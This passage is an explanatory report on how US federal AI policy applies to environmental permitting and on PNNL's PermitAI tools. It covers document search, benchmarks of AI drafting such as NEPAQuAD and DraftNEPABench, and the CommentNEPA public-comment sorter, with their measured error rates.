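OMB sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. The last column of the table suggests how an agency could apply each one to a screening tool.

| Practice | What OMB requires | For a screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tests that reflect real conditions, and a plan to reduce risks. If the agency can't see the code or data, it must query the tool or have the vendor run the agency's test data. | Run old applications that experts have reread, including many that needed fuller review. |
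| Impact assessment | A document covering purpose, expected benefit, data quality, effects on the public, costs and reassessment dates, with an independent review and a signature accepting the risk. | Compare the tool with staff who screen by hand. |
| Monitoring | Repeated testing and human review, where feasible, to detect harm or changes in the tool or its use. | Reread a sample of cleared files, and retest after every change to the model or the rules. |
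| Training | Periodic training specific to the tool. | Show staff the kinds of project that the tool gets wrong. |
| Human oversight | Oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. | Give a named specialist the power to overrule the tool or switch it off. |
| Appeal | Timely human review for affected individuals, when appropriate. An existing appeals process can serve. | Let applicants contest a needless EA, and publish exclusions so that neighbors can object. |
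| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment on the tool, where appropriate. | Provide a public contact and an error form for staff. |

The impact assessment has to address privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but OMB does not mention environmental harm. An agency that copies OMB's headings into a template could complete the assessment without asking what happens to a wetland when the tool is wrong, so a permitting office should add that question.

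Pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify and track each pilot, and people who may interact with the AI should be able to opt out where possible. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The exemption matters in permitting because most of the PermitAI tools are still in testing. An office joining such a test should ask for the end date, because a trial without one is hard to call limited in duration. For any high-impact use, the office should also ask for the chief AI officer's certification.

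A chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular tool after finding in writing that the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary. The new permitting deadlines may tempt agencies to claim that testing is an unacceptable impediment. But a late permit is not obviously a failure of critical operations, and an untested tool could cause further delay if its errors lead to a lawsuit.

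The Coast Guard's bridge-permit system falls under a second waiver rule because the Coast Guard is part of the Department of Homeland Security. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the department's AI directive now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including bans on particular uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and have no expiration date. But the waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21's requirements should remain in force. Bridge-permit staff should therefore ask for the paperwork OMB requires, even if the department has waived its own.

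### Interior's order and its "human in the loop"

The Department of the Interior leads so many energy reviews that its AI rules will affect many permits. It lists its AI order as Secretary's Order 3444, dated September 17, 2025. *Burgum launches AI initiative at Interior Department* (Richards, 2025) reports that the order requires a chief AI officer to work under the secretary. According to Beveridge & Diamond, the order covers "permitting efficiency" and counts "streamlined environmental reviews" among the results so far. It also requires a "human-in-the-loop" and directs staff to make sure the department keeps "oversight and accountability".

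That phrase guarantees that a person takes part, but it does not specify who that person is, what they must read, or whether they can stop the tool. For AI in general, McMaster's compliance plan, from the same month, describes humans in the loop who "review and accept" the output, which someone could do with one click. For high-impact uses, it promises "meaningful human oversight, intervention, and accountability". The classification therefore also affects how much the human has to do.

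The Department of the Interior has since issued two more memos. *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) complements the order and M-25-21 without replacing either, and *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sets procedures for buying AI by contract.

The Department of Energy (2025) is more specific about who answers for mistakes. Its policy gives users "ultimate responsibility" for the accuracy, completeness and appropriateness of any AI output they rely on. This makes it clear whom to ask about an error, but it could also leave a junior specialist answering for mistakes when other people chose the tool and set the schedule.

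### How agencies classify their tools in public

Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. McMaster promises that Interior will also publish its reasons for granting waivers and for approving or denying high-impact uses. Under the previous memo, the Department of the Interior (2024) reported that it had no AI uses that affected safety or rights.

The Defense Department, which includes the Army Corps of Engineers, does not have to list individual uses of AI. The public may therefore never see an inventory entry for the Corps's new permit system, even if the Corps adds AI to it.

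In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that agencies across the government have often concluded that a tool is not high-impact if it does not make the decision directly. Anex-Ries was describing inventories in general, not permitting tools. If permitting offices reason the same way, they will list search, sorting and drafting tools, and perhaps screening tools, as not high-impact. An entry that says only "a human makes the final decision" does not answer OPM's question about what justifies that decision.

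### Whether the rules are enough

The case for the present rules is that officials still make the decisions. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies too often assumed any use of AI in hiring was high-impact, and that AI used alongside human judgment "leads to better outcomes". Domenech's argument that permitting tools take over mundane tasks supports the same view. Few people would want an impact assessment for a search box, and specialists and sometimes the courts already examine NEPA reviews.

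Critics worry that the minimum practices may not cover tools that influence a decision without formally making it. Anex-Ries gives the example of a hiring tool that assesses and recommends candidates, which is likely to affect who gets the job. A drafting tool can also influence a permit decision, for example by leaving out an unfavorable survey.

OPM's reasoning partly supports the critics, because it exempts a tool only if an official independently reviews the underlying record. That review takes time, and saving time is the main reason to use the tool. If BLM's biologist reads all the surveys, the agency saves mainly the time it would have taken to write the section. If the biologist reads only the draft, the agency saves more time but loses its argument that the tool is not high-impact. A later section covers how well such reviewers catch mistakes.

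Outsiders have little power to correct a wrong classification. OMB states that M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so the power company's opponents could challenge the permit, but they could not sue under the memo over how BLM classified its software. The agency's chief AI officer can reclassify a tool at any time but is also responsible for promoting AI.

The safest course is to treat screening tools as high-impact from the start, and drafting tools too unless the agency can document independent review. OPM and Anex-Ries agree that agencies may still use tools labeled high-impact. The label mostly adds work for staff, and much of that work, such as testing the tool and recording who checked its output, would also help the agency defend the permit in court.

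### Checklist before first use

Every AI tool should have:

- **A description** of the step it performs, the version in use and what it must not do, ready for the public inventory where one applies.
- **A signed classification** that names the decision the tool affects and what will justify that decision. A permitting office should write one even where OMB does not require it.
- **Security approval**, and a privacy assessment if the tool handles personal information.
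- **A contract** that protects the agency's data and, for a language model, includes the terms on unbiased AI and a way for staff to report violations.
- **A named official** who answers for the output, with time to check it and authority to reject it.
- **A plan for keeping records.** Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, AI output can become a federal record when an agency relies on it in a decision. The guidance also lets agencies destroy some intermediate records once the next version exists, so the office should decide in advance which drafts and logs to keep.

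A high-impact tool also needs:

- **Test results** from the agency's own files, with the error rates that the agency will accept.
- **A completed impact assessment**, with comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the tool and the signature of the person accepting the risk.
- **A monitoring schedule**, and a level of error at which staff must stop using the tool.
- **Trained operators**, and a way to go back to manual review the same day.
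- **A route for appeals and feedback** that applicants and neighbors can find.
- **The pilot certificate or waiver**, if the agency is relying on one to skip any of these.

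## Searching past reviews and drafting new sections

The specialists reviewing the power company's line would start with what agencies have already written. Another office may have studied the same protected bird in the next valley, or worked out how far tower foundations should be from a riverbank. PermitAI has tools for finding this material and drafting new text from it.

### Building the collection

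SearchNEPA and ChatNEPA draw on the National Environmental Policy Act Text Corpus (NEPATEC), which PNNL has released in three versions. For the first, in June 2024, PNNL downloaded 35,427 PDFs of impact statements and related files from EPA's website, matched them to project records and kept 28,212. The second, *NEPATEC v2.0* (Munikoti, Nally and colleagues, 2025), came out in August 2025 and added files from the Department of Energy, BLM and the Agriculture Department (mostly its Forest Service). The third came out in August 2026 and added files from the Army Corps, the Department of Homeland Security and the bureau that manages offshore energy. It holds 188,330 files from 81,347 projects, according to PNNL's *National Environmental Policy Act Text Corpus (NEPATEC3.0)*.

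Impact statements account for 15% of the projects in the third version but 74% of its 10.2 million pages, while exclusions account for 56% of the projects and less than 3% of the pages. A full-text search will therefore tend to return impact statements, so someone who wants to see how BLM handled earlier pole replacements should start by limiting the search to exclusions.

Filtering depends on labels, and most of the old PDFs had few or none. For the second version, Munikoti and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model read pages from each file and fill in up to 14 labels, such as lead agency, project type and location. Experts had labeled about 300 documents by hand, and the team reworded the model's instructions to make its labels match the experts'. On Department of Energy exclusions, the model got the project type right 48% of the time at first and 92% by the end.

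Nearly every label reached 90% or more in this way, but the team tuned and tested the model on the same documents, which inflates the scores. In a later, more convincing check, ten reviewers compared the labels on 643 documents with the PDFs and gave them an average of 4.48 out of 5. Labels on impact statements scored highest. The exclusion category on BLM files averaged only 3.76, though the team had deliberately sampled extra documents that cite several categories.

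A filtered search can miss a document that has the wrong label. For impact statements, the model matched the experts on 91% of project types, 92% of lead agencies and 95% of locations. If those errors were independent and each one hid a document, a search using all three filters would return about 80% of the relevant statements and omit the rest without warning. The reviewers' high marks suggest that the real loss is smaller, but staff should still repeat any important search with fewer filters.

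Munikoti and colleagues list other gaps in the second version. Files from the Department of Energy's website stopped at October 2023 and those from BLM's at May 2024, although newer impact statements came in through EPA. Old scans often produced garbled text. A quarter of the impact-statement projects had no draft, final statement or record of decision, usually because EPA's comment letters were the only files available. For those projects, a user could read EPA's criticism of a draft without seeing the response from the agency that wrote it.

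Duplicates can also mislead by inflating counts. BLM led the review of the Thacker Pass lithium mine in Nevada and issued the final statement in December 2020. The Department of Energy later adopted that statement for a loan decision, added a few cover pages naming itself as lead agency, and filed it again. Both agencies and EPA now hold copies. Someone who asks how many agencies have studied lithium mining in the area could count one analysis two or three times.

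The third version should help with some of this. It has 637,477 map images and 42 kinds of label, including publication dates and whether a document is programmatic. The maps matter for long projects because the second version reduced a project that crossed several counties to one point at the center of their combined area. For an eighty-mile power line, that point could be far from the line.

### Asking SearchNEPA and ChatNEPA a question

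PNNL launched SearchNEPA in late 2024, and federal staff at five departments and agencies can test it. A BLM biologist might use the filters or a map of past projects to narrow the collection to impact statements for power lines in two western states, then type a question. Government Executive (2024) reported that an early version searched by meaning, summarized what it found, and showed each project's timeline and related documents.

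To search by meaning, software turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It does the same with the user's question and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This helps when agencies use different headings for the same subject, as they do for scenery. The method is less useful for telling apart passages that share a subject but differ in one detail, such as which bank of the river a survey covered.

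ChatNEPA, the conversational assistant built into SearchNEPA, answers questions from the documents and can summarize or compare them. PNNL says it designed the answers so users can check each claim against its source. That works well for a narrow question, such as how far one earlier line kept its towers from nests, because the biologist can open the cited page. SearchNEPA's assistants also take broad questions about trends across many reviews, but those answers are much harder to check. A user can confirm the examples by opening the cited pages, but can't tell from them whether the search missed reviews that would have changed the answer.

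Old reviews also don't describe current conditions at the site. For those, PNNL offers NEPA-MCP, free software that connects an AI agent to more than 20 sources of federal data on wetlands, floodplains, protected species and similar subjects. Its maps show which layers loaded, which came back empty and which failed to load, so an analyst can tell whether a blank map means there are no mapped wetlands or the wetlands database was down.

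### NEPAQuAD, an early test of question answering

*Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (Meyur, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduced NEPAQuAD, the first public test of language models on this material. It was built from nine impact statements, with NEPA experts picking ten passages from each. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote questions and answers from the passages, and the researchers discarded the poor ones, leaving 1,590, about half of them yes-or-no questions.

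The team then put the questions to five models from 2023 and 2024 with four different kinds of help:

| What the model received with the question | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% to 67% |
| The whole impact statement | 60% to 66% |
| The three best-matching passages (RAG) | 73% to 75% |
| The exact passage behind the question | 73% to 81% |

In NEPAQuAD, three of the five models did worse when given the whole environmental impact statement than when given no text. This may be partly because GPT-4 and Claude could not take in the longest statements, so the team had to cut them short. Retrieval did nearly as well as giving the model the right passage, but the software had at most nine statements to search. NEPAQuAD did not test the harder problem of finding the right page among ten million.

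Experts checked a sample of 100 entries from the answer key and, by majority vote, judged 7% of the reference answers wrong, so even a perfect model would probably have lost points. GPT-4 also did much of the grading on the open questions. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because newer models handle long documents far better, and the advantage of giving a model three passages instead of a whole statement may have shrunk or disappeared.

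### From answering questions to drafting

To draft a new section, a writer has to decide what belongs in it, gather facts from several reports, reconcile them and put them in the order the agency expects. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, PermitAI's drafting tool, WriteNEPA, generates a skeleton of the section, fills in the blanks from predefined sources, and checks the draft against authorized federal data. A specialist then verifies and edits the result.

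The laboratory's slides on WriteNEPA cite an evaluation called DraftNEPABench, which tested general-purpose coding agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, not WriteNEPA. PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) lists DraftNEPABench among PermitAI's tools, but it is a standardized test that agencies can't use to draft anything. DraftNEPABench provides the best public evidence on how well AI drafts parts of an impact statement.

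*DraftNEPABench*, which Acharya, Lakha and colleagues presented at a computing conference in May 2026, contains 102 drafting tasks based on 22 published impact statements. Nineteen experts who had worked on such statements wrote the tasks. Each task is to write one section or part of one. In the published statements, these passages averaged 1,266 words and six references. The most common topics are biological resources (14 tasks) and water (9). Only three tasks cover purpose and need, and one covers alternatives.

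For each task, an expert wrote an instruction and a grading rubric. The instruction describes the project, lists the reference documents, and specifies what the draft should contain and what would make it good. The rubric lists specific criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Together the rubrics contain more than 350 criteria, which Acharya and colleagues grouped under four headings. Accuracy covers the facts and details that the task requires, clarity covers tone and precision, reference covers citations, and structure covers whether every part is present and in the right place.

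The three agents were OpenAI's Codex CLI running GPT-5, Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5. For comparison, the same models wrote drafts without an agent, using a basic RAG setup that gave them passages retrieved from the references. Every system wrote five drafts for each task. Each of the three models then scored every draft five times against the rubric and the published section.

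### One task, from instruction to grade

One task, which Acharya and colleagues print in shortened form, is to describe land use and scenery at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico for an impact statement on disposing of surplus plutonium. The references include a 1986 BLM handbook on rating how strongly a structure stands out from its surroundings. The expert wanted five paragraphs in a set order. The second had to cover geology, vegetation, what the public can see of the site, and the extent of its lights at night. A good draft would also define its terms and include a map.

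An agent starts by reading the instruction and writing a plan. It converts the reference PDFs to text, explores them, extracts useful figures and writes the draft. Then it checks the draft for completeness and saves the final version. This took Codex about 8 minutes per task on average, Claude Code 12 and Gemini CLI 14.

The rubric for this task has six criteria for accuracy and one each for structure, references and clarity. The accuracy criteria include the correct acreage, access and distance to the nearest off-site receptor (roughly, the closest place outside the fence where people could be affected) for TA-55, one of the laboratory's technical areas.

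The paper does not print a graded draft of this section, so this example is invented. The draft has all five paragraphs, good definitions and a neutral tone, but it gives TA-55 the acreage of a neighboring area and omits the distance to the nearest receptor. A judge might give it 5 for structure, 5 for clarity and 4 for references. Its accuracy scores might be three 4s, two 3s and a 2 for TA-55. The rubric defines a 2 as incomplete or containing multiple factual errors. The nine scores average 3.8.

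That is about the best agent's average across the whole benchmark. A draft can therefore earn a respectable score with one wrong number and one missing number about the building that matters most. The rubric gives the TA-55 facts the same weight as the tone of the prose.

### Clear prose and weaker facts

The agents did much better than the RAG setup. These are the averages across the three model judges, out of 5:

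| System | Accuracy | Clarity | Reference | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 3.75 |
| Codex CLI | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.23 | 3.52 | 3.27 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.37 | 3.38 | 2.90 |
| GPT-5 with RAG | 1.90 | 4.11 | 3.04 | 1.63 | 2.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with RAG | 1.72 | 4.02 | 2.71 | 1.46 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with RAG | 1.68 | 4.10 | 2.61 | 1.63 | 2.21 |

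The agents probably scored higher than the RAG setup partly because they could read whole documents, search the web and revise their work, while the RAG setup wrote each draft in a single attempt from the retrieved passages. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence of how a more elaborate retrieval system such as SearchNEPA would perform.

The six systems differed little in clarity but much more in accuracy. GPT-5 with RAG scored 4.11 for clarity and 1.90 for accuracy, so its typical draft read well but had serious errors or gaps. Gemini CLI's drafts were less clear than those of all three RAG systems but considerably more accurate. A manager who chose a system by how well a few sample drafts read could easily pick the wrong one.

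Factual errors in an AI-written draft can be hard to spot because a language model writes just as smoothly when the facts are wrong. When a junior colleague writes a muddled paragraph, the reviewer knows to check the facts more closely. Suppose a draft says that surveyors found twelve nests within a mile of the power line, but the figure belongs to an alternative route. The sentence looks normal, so the biologist reviewing it will catch the error only by checking the survey. Omissions are even harder to catch because there is no sentence to check.

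The accuracy score reflects both errors and omissions, so a 3.47 does not mean that about 30% of the statements were false. Acharya and colleagues do not report how many statements were false. That number would be more useful to a reviewer than an average grade, and an agency running its own trial should record it.

### What the experts found

For 25 of the tasks, the experts who had written them also graded drafts, without knowing which agent had produced which. Each expert saw one draft per agent. Their scores differ from the model judges' in ways that matter:

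| Agent | Model judges, overall | Experts, overall | Experts, accuracy | Experts, clarity | Experts, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.72 | 4.10 | 4.12 | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.88 | 3.43 | 3.30 | 3.62 | 2.76 |
| Codex CLI | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.06 | 3.18 | 3.22 |

The experts and all the model judges ranked Claude Code first, including the judges made by its competitors, so a model's preference for its own writing can't explain its lead. But the experts put Gemini CLI ahead of Codex, reversing the judges' order. On individual tasks, a judge's score differed from the expert's by an average of 0.54 to 0.86 points, more than the gap between one agent and the next in the judges' overall ranking. Model judges can separate a strong system from a weak one, but they aren't reliable enough to approve a particular draft.

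The experts also saw almost no gap between clarity and accuracy in Claude Code's drafts, which weakens the claim that the best agent is better at writing clearly than at getting facts right. The experts may have differed from the judges because they read selected drafts and were told to accept newer information where appropriate, while the judges tended to mark down anything that departed from the published section. Outside experts who graded 33 of the drafts were stricter on accuracy than the tasks' own authors. All of these graders had a rubric listing the facts to look for, which a BLM reviewer with a new draft would not have unless somebody wrote one.

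The experts' comments are more useful than their scores for deciding how to use these tools. Gemini CLI followed outlines well but put data in the wrong place, was vague about geography and used generic NEPA phrases. Codex was concise, but some of its drafts were almost usable as written while others would have taken longer to fix than to write from scratch. Experts judged several of Claude Code's drafts to be at least as good as the published section, but found occasional data errors. Its drafts also ran long, which is a drawback because the law limits most impact statements to 150 pages.

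Experts also found the agents most dependable on straightforward descriptions of existing conditions, such as air quality, and less consistent on sections that required them to combine data from several places or use judgment. For the power line, this suggests starting the agents on the air-quality baseline and having people compare the routes.

The judges' scores complicate this advice, because the agents did as well or better on harder tasks, which experts had rated from 1 to 4 by how much effort they would take a person. Claude Code's score from the Gemini judge, for instance, was 3.82 on the easiest tasks and 4.27 on the hardest. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the harder tasks may come with clearer constraints and more context. If so, detailed instructions may help an agent more than an easy subject does. The tasks that take an office's staff longest may therefore not be the hardest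 for the software.

### How far the scores apply to a real review

The experts read 75 of the 1,530 drafts that the agents produced. For each task and agent, they saw only the draft that the model judges had ranked best of five, so their 4.10 for Claude Code is better read as a score for its good drafts than for the one a user would get on the first try. An agency could also generate five drafts and have models choose one, but not in the same way, because the benchmark's judges had an expert's rubric and the finished section from the published statement. For a new power line, the finished section does not exist yet.

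Every task also came with the right sources. In a real review, much of the work is finding sources, noticing when one is missing and deciding which to trust. The biologist on the power line project might have a folder of forty reports, including two surveys of the same bird that disagree. OpenAI (2026), which helped design the benchmark, acknowledges that the tasks are well specified and leave out much of the ambiguity and discretion in real permitting decisions. It also warns that models may not flag incomplete, inconsistent or outdated sources unless someone explicitly tells them to. A draft could therefore quote a 2014 nest count even though the folder also contains one from 2024.

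Outdated material affected the benchmark too. Some of the published sections cited old regulations or lacked citations, and agents lost points for using newer information from the web. OpenAI says some apparent errors came from old references and weak grading criteria, and that the team had to correct the rubrics. These problems probably made the agents look worse than they were in some cases.

The agents may also have had an advantage they wouldn't have on a new project. The statements are public, so an agent might have found the section it was supposed to write on the web, or its model might have seen that section in training.

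None of the four scores measures whether a section would survive in court. Acharya and colleagues say that the criteria do not fully reflect legal defensibility or the particulars of a project. A section can describe every wetland correctly and still fail because the agency ignored a reasonable alternative or drew a conclusion that does not follow from the evidence. The benchmark has just one task on alternatives, so it offers almost no information about the part of an impact statement that the deciding official uses to choose a route.

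OpenAI's role calls for some caution because it sells one of the agents, although the experts rated its agent lowest of the three. OpenAI's headline claim is that agents could cut drafting time by up to about 15%, an estimate a later section examines.

### Newer models

The agents in DraftNEPABench ran on models from 2025, which are now well behind the best available. On the research group Epoch AI's general capability index, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), the best performer in DraftNEPABench, scores about 147, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162. Models gained about 21 points in the two and a half years before Sonnet 4.5 and about 16 in the eight months after it.

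Today's agents would very probably score higher on these tasks. It is harder to guess how much of the gain would be in accuracy, because a general index does not measure whether a model puts the right acreage next to the right building. The published DraftNEPABench scores still cover only the 2025 models. PNNL has since released NEPABench, a broader suite of tests for NEPA work, and has put the DraftNEPABench tasks online. PNNL explains on the dataset's page that it withheld the reference text for some tasks so that others can test models more fairly. An agency or vendor could therefore rerun the test on a current model.

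A permitting office would learn more from a small trial on its own work. The office could take ten sections from recent environmental impact statements that are unlikely to be in the model's training data, turn off web access, and have specialists write the rubrics before anyone sees a draft. The specialists should grade the first draft of each section, count false claims and omissions separately, and record how long the corrections took.

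The office should also plant problems in the source folders: an outdated survey beside its replacement, two reports that disagree about the same nest count, and a reference to a missing appendix. It could then run each task twice, once with a plain instruction and once with an added sentence telling the model to list every conflict and gap. Comparing the results would show whether OpenAI's warning still holds for the model in use, and whether the added sentence is enough to fix the problem.

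## Sorting and summarising public comments

If BLM asks the public to comment on its draft EIS for the power line, it might receive 3,000 letters. Most of the writers would say that the towers will spoil the view or that the region needs the electricity. One might be a retired hydrologist who has noticed that the draft puts a tower foundation in the river's flood channel, because the engineers used an outdated map. BLM could answer most of the other letters in a few paragraphs, but it might have to change the route because of the hydrologist's.

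### What an agency owes commenters

An agency has to consider what commenters say and respond to any point that could change its analysis or decision, but it doesn't have to do what they ask or write back to each of them. BLM could satisfy this duty by moving the tower or explaining why the foundation would survive a flood. If it ignored the point and opponents sued, a court could set the permit aside because BLM had overlooked a relevant problem.

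For regulations, this duty comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. For permits, it comes mainly from each agency's NEPA procedures and the Administrative Procedure Act's ban on arbitrary decisions. The 2023 amendments to NEPA also require agencies to invite comments on alternatives and effects in the notice of intent, before they write the draft.

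The content of comments matters much more than their number. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, note that the act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Counts are also unreliable. Until September 2026, the government's comment website let anyone enter how many people a comment represented. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe trying this on a BLM docket, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

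Some agencies use AI for something close to counting votes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Officials may want that information, but it wouldn't help the Bureau of Land Management find a hydrologist's letter among the comments.

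### How experts sort letters by hand

Specialists first mark the passages that make a substantive point, a step called bracketing. They then sort each passage into a topic, or "bin", such as "terrestrial ecology" or "cultural resources", so that the right expert can answer it. Passages that are out of scope or make no substantive point go into bins that get a general reply. The team then produces a comment-response report, which summarizes the points and gives the agency's answers.

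Written guidance tells the team what belongs in each bin, but Raab and colleagues found that experts apply it differently. "Lumpers" bracket a whole page to keep the context, while "splitters" cut it into several comments so that each can go to a different bin.

The work takes about five minutes per comment, according to PNNL's *CommentNEPA* (2025), a set of slides by the tool's developers. If each letter contained four comments, BLM's 3,000 letters would take 1,000 hours. By 2024, at least seven federal agencies were using AI tools to analyze comments, according to *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025).

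### CommentNEPA's four stages

CommentNEPA, PermitAI's comment tool, starts with the letters, a short description of the project and the experts' guidance on topics. It uses the narrow-step design described earlier. In a 2024 trial, PNNL had tried giving a model one instruction for the whole job, and the results were inconsistent. The current version has four stages:

1. The model summarizes each letter's main concerns, ignoring who wrote it and in what tone.
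2. Using both the summary and the original letter, it lists the writer's concerns and copies out quotes that support each one.
3. It assigns each concern to one or more topics from the experts' list.
4. It summarizes the concerns in each topic, with citations to the letters.

Ignoring who wrote a comment helps the tool treat a rancher's letter like a law firm's. But the author sometimes matters, because a Tribe describing a burial site or a state wildlife agency reporting its own bird counts knows things that other commenters don't. For comments like these, specialists should follow the citation back to the letter to see who wrote it.

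### Its safeguards

After the second stage, ordinary code checks that each quote appears in the source letter, allowing for small differences in the text. This catches invented quotes, but not real sentences taken out of context or sentences the model never quoted.

The second safeguard is the software's log of every instruction, input and output. If the final summary on water doesn't mention the flood map, a specialist could open the record for the hydrologist's letter, see whether the model dropped the point or filed it under another topic, and correct the result. But the specialist would first have to suspect that something was missing. The log also can't fully explain why the model dropped the point. According to SEJ, Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI center at the University of Florida, says people generally can't tell how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.

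The third safeguard is to learn from occasional expert ratings. At each stage, the model grades its own output and tries again, and the software keeps the version with the best grade. When an expert rates the same output, the software penalizes the model's grade by the square of the difference between the two scores. If the expert gives a summary 4 out of 10, the penalty is 25 when the model gives it 9 and 1 when the model gives it 5. The software then favors the grading instructions with the lowest penalties, so a few expert ratings can improve the grades on thousands of outputs.

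Without expert ratings, the only check on the model's work is a model's own judgment. This check is weak, because *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that model judges' ratings of summaries don't match people's well. Raab and colleagues used a toy problem, counting words that contain rare letters, to demonstrate the method for choosing instructions. They leave open whether expert feedback improves comment sorting. Because learning changes the instructions partway through a docket, BLM should rerun the early batches with the final instructions.

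### The 2025 test

Raab and colleagues ran CommentNEPA on 1,616 letters from four past reviews, without expert feedback, and compared its output with the experts' original work.

| Past review | Letters | Topics | Quote recall | Quote precision | Topic recall | Topic precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLM's Western Solar Plan | 1,198 | 62 | 23.5% | 72.7% | 50.7% | 35.7% |
| Migratory bird permits | 287 | 26 | 17.9% | 80.8% | 48.9% | 49.8% |
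| Comanche Peak nuclear plant | 82 | 39 | 30.1% | 58.0% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Columbia nuclear fuel factory | 49 | 19 | 47.0% | 90.7% | 57.1% | 53.8% |
| All | 1,616 | | 23.1% | 73.7% | 49.9% | 38.1% |

Suppose a landowner writes to BLM about the power line, and experts would mark 13 sentences of the letter as important. At roughly the average rates, CommentNEPA would quote three of those 13, plus one that the experts would not have marked. On average, the tool leaves out more than three-quarters of the sentences that experts would mark (a quote recall of 23.1%), but experts would agree with most of the quotes it does pick (a quote precision of 73.7%).

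Suppose the experts would file the letter under four topics: birds, herbicides, road access and alternative routes. The tool would pick about five topics, two of which would match the experts' choices. A topic recall of 49.9% means the landowner's point about birds has only about an even chance of reaching the biologist under that heading. A topic precision of 38.1% means the experts didn't choose most of the topics the tool assigns.

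Raab and colleagues warn that this is not a like-for-like comparison. Experts mark whole passages, while CommentNEPA looks for the few sentences that best support each concern, so it could catch every concern and still have low quote recall. Experts also give each passage a single topic, while the tool can assign several to one sentence. For example, an expert filed one letter about the solar plan under "Preferred Alternative", while CommentNEPA filed it under that topic as well as wildlife, exclusion zones and general impacts. The letter discussed all of these, but the scoring counts the extra topics as mistakes.

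These differences explain some of the low scores, but probably not all. The tool can assign several topics, which should make it easier to include the expert's choice, yet it missed half of those choices. Raab and colleagues think it may be confusing similar topics, and topic precision was indeed highest where there were the fewest topics. But a concern filed under a similar topic can still go to someone who can't answer it. Some omissions are also more obvious than a mix-up between similar topics. In one example in PNNL's slides, experts had filed a letter under five topics, including "Public Outreach", but none of the five concerns the tool extracted mentions outreach.

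Quote recall also fell as letters got longer. The tool may overlook material in long documents, or pick only a few quotes however much there is to quote. Experts' habit of bracketing long passages may also contribute. The first two possibilities are worrying for the hydrologist because detailed technical objections tend to come in long letters.

### What has changed since

In slides from 2026, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) said that CommentNEPA had extracted and classified comments "generally similarly" to experts across more than ten real cases. PNNL also claimed that the tool processed over 2,500 comments an hour and saved an average of 94% of the time, which a later section examines. The slides include no recall or precision figures and no explanation of how similarity was judged. PNNL's list of PermitAI publications, which runs to April 2026, has no CommentNEPA evaluation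 newer than the 2025 paper.

The published figures support PNNL's statement in that experts also picked most of the sentences the tool picks, but they don't support it on completeness or topics. The tool may have improved, but an agency should ask for the results from the ten cases before relying on any improvement.

Newer models are still unreliable at sorting comments by topic. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,260 comments about a rule for stores that accept food stamps. The models correctly identified support or opposition 91% to 96% of the time. When choosing from 17 topics written by nutrition experts, they matched the human label only 41% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. All four agreed on the topic for just 30% of the comments. An agency that switches models may therefore get a noticeably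 different account of what the public said.

One difficulty is that many comments could reasonably fit more than one topic. In a smaller test, a human annotator labeled 40 comments, then changed 21 of those labels after seeing the models' labels. A perfect score is therefore unrealistic, and a better standard is how often experts agree with each other.

### How a decisive comment gets lost

The hydrologist's letter might run to forty pages and mention the flood map only once. The first-stage summary might leave that point out, though the second stage also reads the letter and could recover it. The tool might then file the point under the wrong topic, or the topic summary might cover only the objections from 200 people to the height of the towers. If extraction, sorting and topic summary each kept 95% of such points, BLM's final summary would include only about 86% of them.

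Summaries tend to favor points that many people make, but BLM has to answer a decisive point even if only one person makes it. BLM could have the model make a separate list of points that appear in only one or two letters or that dispute a number, a map or a method. Specialists should read that list before the topic summaries.

A point can also pass through all four stages with its meaning changed. In a letter that Raab and colleagues reproduce, the writer asks BLM to choose Alternative 5 of the solar plan "with no provision for variances", or at least a very narrow one. CommentNEPA recorded this as support for Alternative 5 and left out the condition. Someone who read only the paraphrase might think BLM could satisfy the writer by choosing Alternative 5 and allowing many exceptions. The tool had attached the original sentence as a quote, so anyone who opened it would see the condition.

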